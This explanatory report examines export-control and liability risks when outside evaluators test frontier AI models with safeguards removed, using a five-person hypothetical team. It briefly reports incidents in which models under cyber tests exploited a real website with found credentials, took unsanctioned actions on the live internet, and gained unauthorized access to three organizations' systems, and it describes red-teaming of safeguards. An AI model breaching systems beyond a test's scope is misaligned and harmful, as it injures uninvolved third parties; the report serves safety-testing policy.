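# Legal liability and export-control risk when outside testers use frontier AI models without safeguards

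## What outside testers receive and who could be held responsible

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The companies do much of this testing themselves and ask outsiders to do the rest. An outside tester is a person or organization that evaluates a model without belonging to its developer. Outside testers include private organizations such as METR and Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

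For some tests, the developer gives outside testers a version of the model that does not refuse requests. This version can write weapons-relevant instructions or attack real computers, and both can have legal consequences. Export-control law restricts sharing sensitive technical information with foreigners. Certain help with weapons and most unauthorized access to computers are crimes, and people who are harmed can sue under civil law. How these rules apply to good-faith safety tests is largely unsettled. US law matters most because most frontier developers are American, but other countries' laws also apply when, for example, a tester is in London or a damaged server is in Germany.

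### Why testers ask for a model without safeguards

A commercial chatbot usually has two layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters (also called classifiers), separate programs that scan inputs and outputs. An unmitigated model is a test version in which the developer has removed or switched off the refusal training, the filters or both. The industry's term for a model without refusal training is "helpful-only". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a model as one that answers any request, even a harmful one, and says the company gets that behavior through post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training. Switching off the filters takes no retraining and leaves the refusal training in place.

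Testers want these versions because a refusal hides ability. If a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns that a safeguard held on that occasion but very little about what the model knows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the guardrails on released models can obscure the true ceiling of capability. Their main concern is false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists but nobody finds it. Testers can get closer to that ceiling by using a helpful-only model with the filters off. OpenAI used one this way for two 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

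Outside testers now commonly receive models without their full safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards; by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in total. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories give evaluation teams, where appropriate, the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Testers checking whether safeguards work still need them switched on, and the biology and cybersecurity organizations that OpenAI worked with tested models both with and without them.

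### Three ways to hand over a model

In the simplest arrangement, the tester gets remote access, sending prompts through an application programming interface (API) to a model on the developer's servers and receiving only its answers. Alternatively, the tester works on the developer's premises, perhaps with an escort and a locked document room. A third option is for the developer to supply a copy of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer knowing, so developers of closed commercial models have more reason to avoid this option than the other two. Charnock and colleagues recommend API access and on-site work because both reduce the risk of losing the weights. They also raise the extreme case of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, which would require only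 remote access.

Specialists often rank access by depth. Black-box access lets the tester see only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers or the ability to retrain it on new data, and white-box access exposes all of its internals. The ranking is useful for thinking about theft but is a poor guide to legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues place the helpful-only model in the black-box tier, the shallowest of the three, yet a tester who sees only its text may still be reading the most sensitive material the model can produce.

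### One test, five people

Suppose a California developer gives a small US nonprofit remote access to an unmitigated model for three weeks to test what it can do in biology and cyberattacks. The nonprofit's five team members are a US citizen, a Brazilian with US permanent residence, a Canadian and a South African working in San Francisco on visas, and a Briton working from London. All five act in good faith. The schedule is realistic. Its 15 business days are fewer than the 20 or more that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two of Anthropic's 2025 models had only one week.

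Developers give outside testers information before testing begins, because they have to explain what they are handing over. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what UK AISI received when it attacked the company's defenses against biological misuse. The materials included helpful-only model variants, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy on what counts as misuse, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

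A good biology prompt takes expertise to write and can itself contain sensitive information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a Canadian researcher who designs prompts to draw out a protocol for making the toxin ricin. The model responds with text, and in the cyber half of the test it also issues commands, which can reach a machine that nobody meant to include.

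Keeping tests private and keeping the records that export lawyers want are both reasonable aims, but they conflict. To protect the integrity of the test, the Code bars signatories from storing or analyzing a tester's inputs and outputs without express permission, and OpenAI offers some testers an arrangement under which it keeps no data. By contrast, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends comprehensive logging when a developer's own foreign staff use its internal models, and Bloomfield and colleagues would make any special export permission for testing depend on keeping records that the government can inspect. If the nonprofit in the example insists on privacy, it may hold the only record of what the South African read, and the developer could not reconstruct what it had sent.

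When testing ends, the nonprofit writes a report. Under OpenAI's published sample contract terms, the outputs of an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs written approval before publishing. Export law does not restrict published information, but confidential test results generally get no such exemption, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. The developer uses the findings to fix its safeguards, and testing often resumes. In 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed product settings and retrained filters in response, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

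So information moves in both directions many times, which affects who could be held responsible for it. The developer has sent the model's reply to London when it appears on the Briton's screen, but if the US citizen emails the same transcript there the next morning, the nonprofit is the sender.

### The export rules in brief

Two sets of US rules govern the sharing of sensitive technical information. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover goods, software and information with both civilian and military uses. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of proprietary information about producing Nipah virus. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), are stricter and cover military items, including biological agents modified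 for military use. The information these rules control is called "technology" under the EAR and "technical data" under the ITAR. "Controlled information" here means either.

Releasing such information to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. In the example, the Canadian and the South African in San Francisco are therefore foreign persons, but the American and the Brazilian are not. Releasing the information to the Briton is an ordinary export. The destination also matters. Just Security notes that a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no license, while the same transfer to a South African in the United States may trigger the deemed-export rule.

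### Who could answer for a test, and to whom

Real cases arose in the summer of 2026. In one, Irregular, a private security testing firm, was running exercises in which a model must find hidden text by breaking into simulated computers. According to OpenAI (2026), the testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the invented name of one target happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model exploited the real site, then found credentials and used them there. OpenAI had supplied a model with lowered safeguards, Irregular had built the faulty environment, and the site's owner, who had no connection to either company, suffered the intrusion.

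In another case that July, a government body, AISI, ran a cyber test with open internet access and some filters off, conditions that its *Incident Report* (2026) calls "deliberately permissive". Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, directed at what were in practice real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

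Injured parties may not realize they have a claim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems after reaching the internet from a third party's test environment or while interacting with it. Two of the three organizations told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity, according to PBS.

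The table sets out what each possible claimant might allege. Whether the allegation would succeed is a separate matter for each legal route.

| Possible defendant | Export agencies (BIS, DDTC) | Prosecutors | Regulators | Injured third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It released controlled information, or the model itself, to a foreign person without a license | It knowingly helped with a weapon or an intrusion | It broke duties on testing or security, for example under the EU's AI Act | It supplied a dangerous model without enough care |
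| Testing organization | It passed outputs or reports to foreign staff | It attacked computers without permission | It broke rules on its own operations; the AI Act's duties for frontier models fall on developers | It built a test environment that let the model out |
| Individual tester | He or she sent controlled information to a foreign colleague | He or she sought the output, or directed the attack, with a guilty state of mind | Seldom a target | He or she ran the test carelessly |
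| Government host | It shared controlled information with another country's staff | Charges against officials are more plausible than charges against the state | Seldom a target | Its carelessness caused harm, subject to limits on suing a state |

Several defendants can be liable for the same event, and one party's fault does not clear another. Export rules, though, focus on a particular party, the exporter, which the EAR defines by its authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". According to a Just Security analysis of public chatbots, the most defensible candidate is the company that built the model, deployed it and gave the user access. That reasoning seems to fit a commissioned test at least as well. Chatbot operators often cannot tell who is typing, but the developer in a commissioned test knows the nonprofit and can ask for the names of all five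 testers, so it has less excuse for not asking.

### Liability with and without fault

The legal routes differ most in what a claimant must prove about the defendant's state of mind. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the event happened, whatever the defendant intended, knew or took care to prevent. Civil penalties for export violations work this way. Just Security concludes that a developer can therefore be liable even when a user has tricked the model into answering, a step that a model without safeguards does not require.

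Private claims over accidents usually rest on negligence. The owner of the website in the Irregular case would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by not checking that the test network was closed, and that this failure caused a loss. Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. PolicyRisk separates civil export penalties from criminal ones, which apply to willful violations, roughly those where the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

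Suppose the South African reads an answer that turns out to be controlled information, and nobody had a license to show it to her. BIS could seek a civil penalty on those facts alone, or it could just issue a warning. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone knew the release was illegal and went ahead. If the nonprofit's lawyer had warned of exactly this the week before, that evidence might exist. Nobody outside the test has been injured, so there is no one who could sue for damages.

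The remedies include indemnities and safe harbors. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses, and it does not change who is legally liable. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that protects a party from specified legal consequences of its conduct if specified conditions are met.

### Who has raised the worry

Few people have done so in public. Among developers, OpenAI has been the clearest. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the White House in October 2025 for general export authorizations covering safety work. Bloomfield and colleagues, a law professor and two lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, argue that licenses can take a month or more, while developers want tests finished in weeks. They add that researchers may fear prison for having "assisted" in the design of a weapon, although they think the law should not reach good-faith testing. The Just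 Security article draws on the same institute's work. More broadly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing.

This is weak evidence of how much the law deters testing. Bloomfield and colleagues treat OpenAI's request as a sign that the obstacles are real, but a company asking for relief has an interest in saying it is burdened. Neither they nor Lehane cites a penalty, a prosecution or a canceled test. Contracts would show how developers and testers divide the risk, but Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. The excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish cover secrecy and publication, but not who pays if a test goes wrong.

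Developers also have other reasons to hold back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts, some of them from developers, and traces the caution mainly to fears of stolen intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering. The project dealt with security and had Google's support, so its questions may not have covered legal fears. Export powers do affect these companies. In June 2026 an order from the US administration led Anthropic to pull its newest models, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN.

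## When a model's answer counts as export-controlled information

In the example test, the South African asks the unmitigated model a biology question and gets a page of text. Export law matters only if the page contains controlled information, and most pages will not. A lawyer would classify the page much as she would an engineer's memo, by identifying the item the information helps someone make or use, looking for that item on a government list, judging how closely the information relates to it, and checking whether the information is already public. If the page is controlled, the agencies will want to know who exported it.

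### From an answer to a list entry

The EAR's definitions, in BIS's *Part 772*, describe "technology" as information "necessary" for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. Speech, diagrams, formulas and electronic files all count. The ITAR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines the equivalent term, "technical data," to include information "required" for the design, production, operation, repair, testing or modification of defense articles, which are items on a military list. The term also covers software directly related to those articles, as well as some classified information. It excludes scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

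Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information. Just Security argues that this makes sense because a missile schematic poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says more cautiously that the EAR definition "arguably sweeps in outputs" from models. Neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on the point when Just Security published its analysis. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic did not settle it either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order named two models and did not refer to individual outputs. Still, the textual argument for covering outputs is strong, because neither definition contains an exception for machine-written text.

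The next step is to find the item on a control list, starting with the US Munitions List for military items, because the EAR does not cover anything that the State Department alone controls. The EAR's own list, the Commerce Control List, has ten categories, each with five groups, including one for technology. The biology half of the example test mostly concerns the category for materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and the cyber half concerns computers and information security. Nuclear questions can fall outside both sets of rules. According to BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the EAR covers, the Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* notes that the Energy Department's rules have their own exclusions for some public information.

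An item on neither list can still fall under the EAR, but it usually doesn't need a license unless the sender knows of a weapons use. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes long-standing "catch-all" rules that cover any US-origin technology in that situation. British law is similar. Faizul Azman, a barrister, argues in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that an AI system may need a UK license if the exporter knows or suspects that its outputs could support weapons of mass destruction programs. A good-faith test has no such end use, so the lists matter more for testers.

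The information must also relate closely enough to the listed item. For most entries on the Commerce list, the EAR controls only information that is "required", which BIS defines as "peculiarly responsible" for the feature that puts the item on the list. In BIS's example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Methods A, B and C can produce a 399 MHz version, and adding D and E brings it to 400 MHz or more, so only D and E are "required" for the controlled product. By the same logic, general advice on keeping a laboratory clean would normally be free to share, but a step peculiar to producing a listed toxin would not.

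This legal standard differs from the biology testers' measure of how much a reply would help a novice. In an example about military aircraft, BIS says that information peculiar to a controlled item counts "regardless of significance". A minor detail can therefore be controlled even if it wouldn't help anyone much. An alarming reply may fall outside the controls if it is about something that isn't on any control list.

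Cyber tests also produce computer code. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version that programmers read and write, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. If the model writes a controlled attack tool as source code, showing it to the Canadian in San Francisco is a deemed export, but giving her only the compiled program is not. Sending either version to London is an ordinary export. Much of the code from a cyber test will not be controlled. BIS defines "intrusion software" as programs built to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections and then extract data or change how another program runs. Meeting that definition does not by itself create a license requirement, which depends on the list entry that uses the term.

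Just Security estimates that an expert needs hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled. Either agency will give an official answer on request, but no one can request an answer about a reply before the model writes it. A three-week test can produce thousands of replies, so in practice the nonprofit and the developer would have to decide in advance which subjects to treat as controlled.

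### What counts as public

The EAR's exclusion for published information applies, in BIS's wording, to unclassified information available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting information on an open website is enough, with a few exceptions. For instance, files that are ready to load into a machine to make certain firearms stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online.

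The ITAR exclusion, called "public domain", is narrower. CustomsMobile's *Title 22*, a commercial copy of the ITAR, lists eight ways for information to qualify, including through bookstores, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Websites are not on the list, and public release in any other form counts only after the responsible government department approves it.

Sources disagree about whether information posted online is in the public domain under the ITAR. Export Law Blog reports that DDTC once took the position that online pictures were not, because the regulation did not mention the internet. The blog mocks that reading, and University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells its researchers that websites without access controls do qualify. A cautious tester would not rely on the university's view, since DDTC enforces the rule. The same paragraph from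 a hobbyist's website could therefore be uncontrolled under the EAR but still carry some risk under the ITAR.

Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research, but the exclusion is poorly suited to commissioned testing. The ITAR limits it to accredited universities and colleges in the United States, so neither the developer nor the nonprofit qualifies. The EAR has no such limit, but it requires that the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may review a draft solely to catch its own confidential information. A broader right to approve or block publication, which some testing contracts contain, would probably defeat the exclusion.

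Even with a more generous contract, responsible testers would not want to publish a working weapons protocol. BIS says that once researchers decide to keep a result restricted, it becomes subject to the EAR. The law therefore treats a tester who withholds a dangerous result less favorably than one who posts it online. However, if researchers voluntarily submit their work to US government review before publication, it counts as "intended to be published" once they release it in line with that review. This could help with the nonprofit's final report, but not with the raw transcripts its staff need to read during the test.

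### Can a model trained on public text only repeat it?

A developer might argue, with some justification, that because it trained the model on public text, the model can only output public information. Just Security accepts that many outputs reproduce public information and qualify for the exclusions. A tester who finds the substance of a reply in a library textbook can make a good case to either agency that the exclusions apply.

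However, the argument fails as a general defense. Some text on the open web is not public in the legal sense. A leaked classified document, for example, does not count as published under the EAR, because the exclusion covers only unclassified information. A reply can also draw on the prompt as well as the training data. A specialist may paste in unpublished laboratory notes and get them back in a more useful order.

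Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model trained entirely on public data can generate combinations and insights that go beyond any single source, and that this is much of the reason for testing it. Under BIS's definition of technology in the EAR, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the changed design is technology for the new one. So if a model improves a published design, information about the improvement is technology for a new item, and it is unpublished even though the original design is public.

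A reply that only assembles public information is harder to classify. Suppose the model takes steps from a dozen open papers and puts them in working order. Just Security says that such structured guidance can be new controlled information. The developer could respond that every statement in it was already public, and the EAR's definition of "published" does not mention compilations. The developer's position is stronger if the reply is a summary whose sources a reader can check, and weaker if its value lies in choices not found in any of the papers, such as which of two conflicting methods to follow. The regulations give no cut-off, and a developer planning a test should expect disagreement on this point.

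A model's answer also does not become public just because the model wrote it for a member of the public. Just Security argues that an individual answer goes to one recipient, while both exclusions require general availability. This is hardly in dispute for an unmitigated model, because the public cannot use it.

The ITAR's controls on "defense services" may apply even when the information is public. These services include helping a foreign person design, produce or use a defense article, and the text of the rule, unlike the definition of technical data, has no exclusion for public-domain information. If a model guided a foreign engineer through a weapons design using only public sources, the State Department could treat that as assistance. The argument is weaker for a test, since a tester who scores answers is not designing or producing anything. Still, showing a public source for every sentence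 of an answer may not be enough to establish that the ITAR doesn't apply.

A model's mistakes may favor developers, because information that does not work is hard to describe as "necessary" or "required" for making anything. Neither definition deals with errors, so this argument is an inference from the wording. It would not help much with a protocol that was mostly right, and perhaps nobody would know during the test which parts were wrong.

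A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which may give model outputs some protection, according to Mark and Scher's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). A company that sued over the June 2026 order argued that outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected in sanctions law. But Harvard Law Review notes that the EAR has no equivalent protection. These arguments might help a defendant in court, but they are too uncertain to rely on when planning a test.

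### The Law Reform Institute's test

The best evidence that models can produce controlled information comes from the Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article. The institute worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analyzed for DDTC whether particular items fell under the ITAR. They asked publicly available frontier models from four leading US developers straightforward questions covering several categories of the US Munitions List. They did not use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

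The result shows that ordinary questions to ordinary products can lead to a control problem, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. The institute describes the work as a proof of concept, and Just Security gives no number of questions or success rate. The team did not manufacture anything to check whether the information was accurate. It also withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a roadmap, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The classification rested on expert judgment, not a DDTC ruling. The article does not explain how the team established that the information was not already in the public domain, which is the point a developer would contest first. The institute campaigns for changes to these rules, so it has some stake in finding a problem.

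For an unmitigated model, most of these limits suggest that the true risk is higher. The institute tested models with their safeguards in place and did not try to get around them. The nonprofit in the example has a model with no safeguards, specialists who know what to ask for, and three weeks. Such a team, working on listed subjects, would very likely get at least one reply that an export lawyer would want to examine. But the institute's test covered only the military list, so it did not measure how often models produce information controlled under the EAR, where most questions about natural pathogens and toxins fall.

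### Who is the exporter?

To be an exporter under the EAR, a person must have the authority of a "principal party in interest". BIS defines principal parties as those who receive the primary benefit of a transaction, "monetary or otherwise", and says they are generally the seller and the buyer. In a commissioned test, the developer gets findings it needs before a release, and the nonprofit gets access and perhaps a fee. Both are in the United States, so both could qualify. The ITAR does not define "exporter", though Just Security reads it as assuming that an exporter controls and carries out the export.

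Just Security argues that the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets an account, whether to screen users and which safeguards to run. The developer's control over any single reply is imperfect, but nobody else has more. On this view, the foreign user receives the export and so cannot also be the exporter. Just Security limits the argument to closed models that the developer itself runs.

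Removing the safeguards makes this case stronger, because a filter is the developer's main means of stopping a particular reply from leaving its servers, and the developer has chosen to switch it off. That choice also affects whether the developer can claim ignorance. BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which an agency can infer from "conscious disregard" of known facts. Civil liability for an unlicensed release does not depend on knowledge, but other EAR offenses do, and so, in effect, does any criminal case. In its first round of testing, a developer may not know whether the model can write controlled information. If that round shows that it can, the developer will find it hard to claim ignorance in the second.

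The tester's role supports the opposite conclusion. The reply exists only because the tester asked for it, and a specialist's prompt may elicit information that the developer's staff would not have known to look for. The developer may even have promised not to read the exchange.

An EAR rule could make the person who types the prompt responsible. Under BIS's definition of "release", any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person" needs the same authorization as an export to that person would. The rule applies to releases made through passwords, decryption keys "or otherwise", so read literally, it covers the South African who types a prompt and receives a controlled answer, and the US citizen who types one while the Canadian watches the screen. This weakens Just Security's claim that a foreign user is only a recipient, because she may have needed authorization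 for her act even if she is not the exporter.

The ITAR version is narrower. It applies to a person who uses "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to open encrypted technical data. This rule fits model use poorly because a prompt does not decrypt anything. Logging in with a password comes closer, but the technical data does not yet exist when the user logs in.

Who counts as the exporter also depends on how the developer provides the model. If AISI tests from London, the developer is clearly the exporter, because it is the only party in the United States that controls the sending. If the nonprofit runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, the developer no longer sends replies, and the nonprofit has the control that Just Security's argument relies on. With remote access, the answer depends largely on who prompts the model. A transfer from the developer to the US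 citizen in San Francisco is not an export under either set of rules, because both parties are in the United States and the recipient is not a foreign person. If he then shares the reply with his colleagues, he makes the first export.

BIS is most likely to pursue the developer for replies that the developer's own servers send to foreign testers, and deliberately removing the safeguards makes that more likely. Writing the prompt can make the tester liable too, but it does not relieve the developer of liability. A contract can say which of them will apply for a license, but BIS can still pursue either one.

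### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

The Export Control Reform Act sets the penalties for EAR violations, and the Arms Export Control Act sets them for ITAR violations. Criminal penalties require a willful violation, but prosecutors generally don't have to prove that the defendant knew which list entry applied.

| Maximum for each violation | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
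| Criminal fine | $1 million | $1 million |
| Prison for an individual | 20 years | 20 years |
| Loss of rights | BIS can bar the violator from exporting | The State Department can bar the violator from ITAR exports |

The civil amounts in dollars date from January 2025. The law adjusts them yearly for inflation, so later figures may differ slightly. A test often involves little or no payment, so the fixed sum would usually apply.

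Each unlicensed release can be a separate violation, so if the South African read 40 controlled replies, the theoretical civil maximum would be about $15 million under the EAR and $51 million under the ITAR. An agency would be unlikely to seek anything close to that for a good-faith test that harmed nobody. No cited penalty involved a model's output, so it is also unclear how an agency would count violations in a transcript. A ban on exporting could hurt a large developer more than the fine, while a single ITAR penalty could exceed a small nonprofit's annual budget.

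BIS and DDTC both treat voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason to reduce a civil penalty, provided that the report arrives before the government learns of the violation from someone else. Under BIS's guidelines, the penalty for an ordinary violation starts from a lower amount if the company disclosed it, and deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against the company. DDTC strongly encourages disclosure and may count a failure to disclose against the violator. A company must report to DDTC when technical data has gone to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

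The agencies can still impose a penalty after a disclosure, and they can refer a willful violation to the Justice Department, which has its own policy on self-reporting. In a commissioned test, both parties also need to cooperate on disclosure. A nonprofit that kept the only transcripts may have no export lawyer to recognize the problem. If only one party reports, that party will normally get the credit, and the government will learn about the other from the report.

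## Which testers may see the output, and under what license

Suppose two replies from the example test are controlled. One gives an unpublished method for producing Nipah virus, which falls under the EAR. The other explains how to adapt a biological agent for military use, which falls under the ITAR. Of the five testers, only the South African needs a license to read the Nipah reply, but the South African, the Canadian and the Briton all need government approval to read the military one.

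### How the deemed-export rule works

Under the EAR, a model's reply that leaves the United States is an export to the country where it arrives, even if an American opens it there. Within the United States, it is an export only if a foreign person learns its contents. BIS counts both viewing and conversation as release, so showing a foreign colleague the reply on a screen or describing it aloud can be an export.

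A deemed export needs a license only if sending the same information to the person's home country would need one, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. BIS also reviews the application as if the information were going to that country, so the South African's application would depend on US policy toward South Africa, even though she works in San Francisco.

The Brazilian's green card keeps the rule from applying, as BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms. People who have had more than one nationality are harder to classify. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares the two tests. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, every citizenship the person has ever held counts, as does any current permanent residency. Suppose the Canadian was born in China and gave up her Chinese citizenship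 years ago. Under the EAR, showing her a controlled reply is an export to Canada. Under the ITAR, it is also an export to China, which is under a US arms embargo. A developer that asks testers only for their current passports would miss her former citizenship.

### The five testers, one by one

The table assumes that each tester has only the nationality given in the example and that nobody has obtained a license in advance.

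| Tester | Nipah production method (EAR) | Military use of a biological agent (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, San Francisco | No license: not a foreign person | No license: not a foreign person |
| Brazilian with US permanent residence, San Francisco | No license: not a foreign person | No license: not a foreign person |
| Canadian on a visa, San Francisco | No license: deemed export to Canada, an Australia Group member | License: the exemption for Canada leaves out biological agents |
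| South African on a visa, San Francisco | License: deemed export to South Africa, which is outside the group | License: South Africa has no comparable exemption |
| Briton, London | No license: ordinary export to the UK, an Australia Group member | License: the exemption for the UK leaves out biological agents |

The Australia Group is a body of governments that coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues count 43 members, including most Western allies. Under BIS's *Part 742*, information on producing most of the listed pathogens and toxins needs a license for every destination except the group's members. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists the members, and Brazil is not among them. Without a green card, the Brazilian would therefore need a license for the Nipah reply too.

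A country's membership in the group does not show how trustworthy a particular tester is. India is a member, as BIS (2018) noted when it moved the country into a more favored category, so an Indian specialist doing the South African's job would need no license. A South African who had since become a permanent resident of Canada would not need one either, because she would count as Canadian under the EAR.

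Even for the group's members, some information requires a license. *Part 742* requires one for production information on two toxins to all destinations, "including Australia, Canada, and the United Kingdom". It identifies the toxins only by their numbers on the Commerce Control List, so a developer has to check the current list before the test. Ricin has long been among the most tightly controlled toxins. If it is one of the two, the Canadian ricin researcher whom Bloomfield and colleagues describe would need a license.

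Where testers work and whom they show the output to can also change the answers. If the US citizen opens the Nipah reply on a laptop in Cape Town, the developer has exported it to South Africa, even though he is a US citizen. If the Briton shows the reply to a South African colleague in the London office, that could need a license too, because passing US-controlled information to a third-country national abroad is a "deemed reexport" to that person's country.

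BIS makes exceptions for foreign employers, and these could help a body such as AISI. An organization abroad that may lawfully receive the information can share it with its regular employees from many other countries if it has effective procedures against diversion and meets one of several further conditions, such as the employee holding a security clearance from the host government. A South African on AISI's permanent staff with a British clearance could therefore read the Nipah reply in London without a US license, unlike the South African in San Francisco. A regular employee is someone employed for at least a year, or someone on a long-term contract who works full time and only for that organization, so an academic whom AISI brought in for a three-week test would not qualify.

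The ITAR gives allies much less leeway. It has exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues explain that these exclude controlled information about biological agents. Few replies about natural pathogens should fall under the ITAR, but a conversation with a model can move into controlled information without warning. A specialist might start by asking how to grow anthrax bacteria and, three prompts later, be reading how to turn the spores into a weapon. The Canadian could lawfully read the start of that transcript but would need DDTC approval to read the end.

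### License exceptions and waiting times

Before anyone applies for a license, a lawyer would check whether a license exception already covers the transfer. The most relevant one for testing is License Exception GOV, set out in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It allows exports to agencies of cooperating governments, including the UK's, for official use on their own territory. Bloomfield and colleagues describe its use for foreign agencies that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefense. AISI might use it for information that would otherwise need a license for export to the UK. The exception does not cover cybersecurity items, so it would not be enough for a test that combined biology with cyberattacks.

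GOV does not cover the nonprofit, because it is a private body working under contract for a private company. If a US agency commissioned the work, the exception could cover technology provided for in the agency's contract with the exporter. The route for joint programs with foreign governments excludes anything listed for reasons of chemical or biological weapons, which rules out most of what a biology test might produce. Another exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, eases many exports to friendly countries, but the eCFR text bars its use for technology relating to most listed pathogens.

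The South African tester's remaining option is an individual license. BIS decides such applications case by case and refuses them if the export would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon. Among other things, it considers what the information is for, how reliable the parties are and whether the recipient can store the material securely. A tester with a clear purpose and good security has a reasonable case on those points. But the sensitivity of the information counts against the application, and the test is designed to find the most sensitive replies.

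Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first license takes a month or more, though this is not an official figure. Even if it took only a month, an application filed on the first day of the nonprofit's three-week test would be approved about a week after the test ended. One round of testing may also require several applications, because each agency has its own criteria and timetable, and fixing the safeguards afterward can involve further transfers.

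Both agencies can issue multiyear authorizations that permit repeated transfers to foreign parties named in advance. This is probably the best option now available for developers that regularly use the same testers. Because the authorization covers specified information and people, regardless of which model produces the information, a developer could presumably apply before the next model exists. The developer would have to describe the information by subject, since nobody knows the replies yet, and a broad description may be harder to get approved. The arrangement also works badly for a specialist whom the nonprofit recruits the week before a test.

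The wait would matter less if most foreign testers came from Australia Group countries and avoided military subjects. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the group's license-free treatment may be enough for some labs under the EAR. BIS also relaxed these controls in 2023, when *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* removed controls on specified pathogens and toxins for group members. The EAR is therefore a smaller obstacle to a typical biology test with British, Canadian and European experts than the general complaint about export licensing suggests. The serious delays involve testers from outside the group, the two excepted toxins and anything under the ITAR.

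### The rule on supporting weapons work anywhere

The deemed-export rule is not a problem for the US citizen or the Brazilian, but another part of the EAR applies to them directly. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, no US person may "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere without a BIS license. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. Because the rule covers activities, it can apply even if no information crosses a border or reaches a foreigner.

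Boston College warns that the meaning of "US person" can vary even within a single set of regulations. For this rule, the EAR's definition includes anyone in the United States, so the Canadian and the South African count as US persons while they work in San Francisco, and only the Briton in London falls outside the definition.

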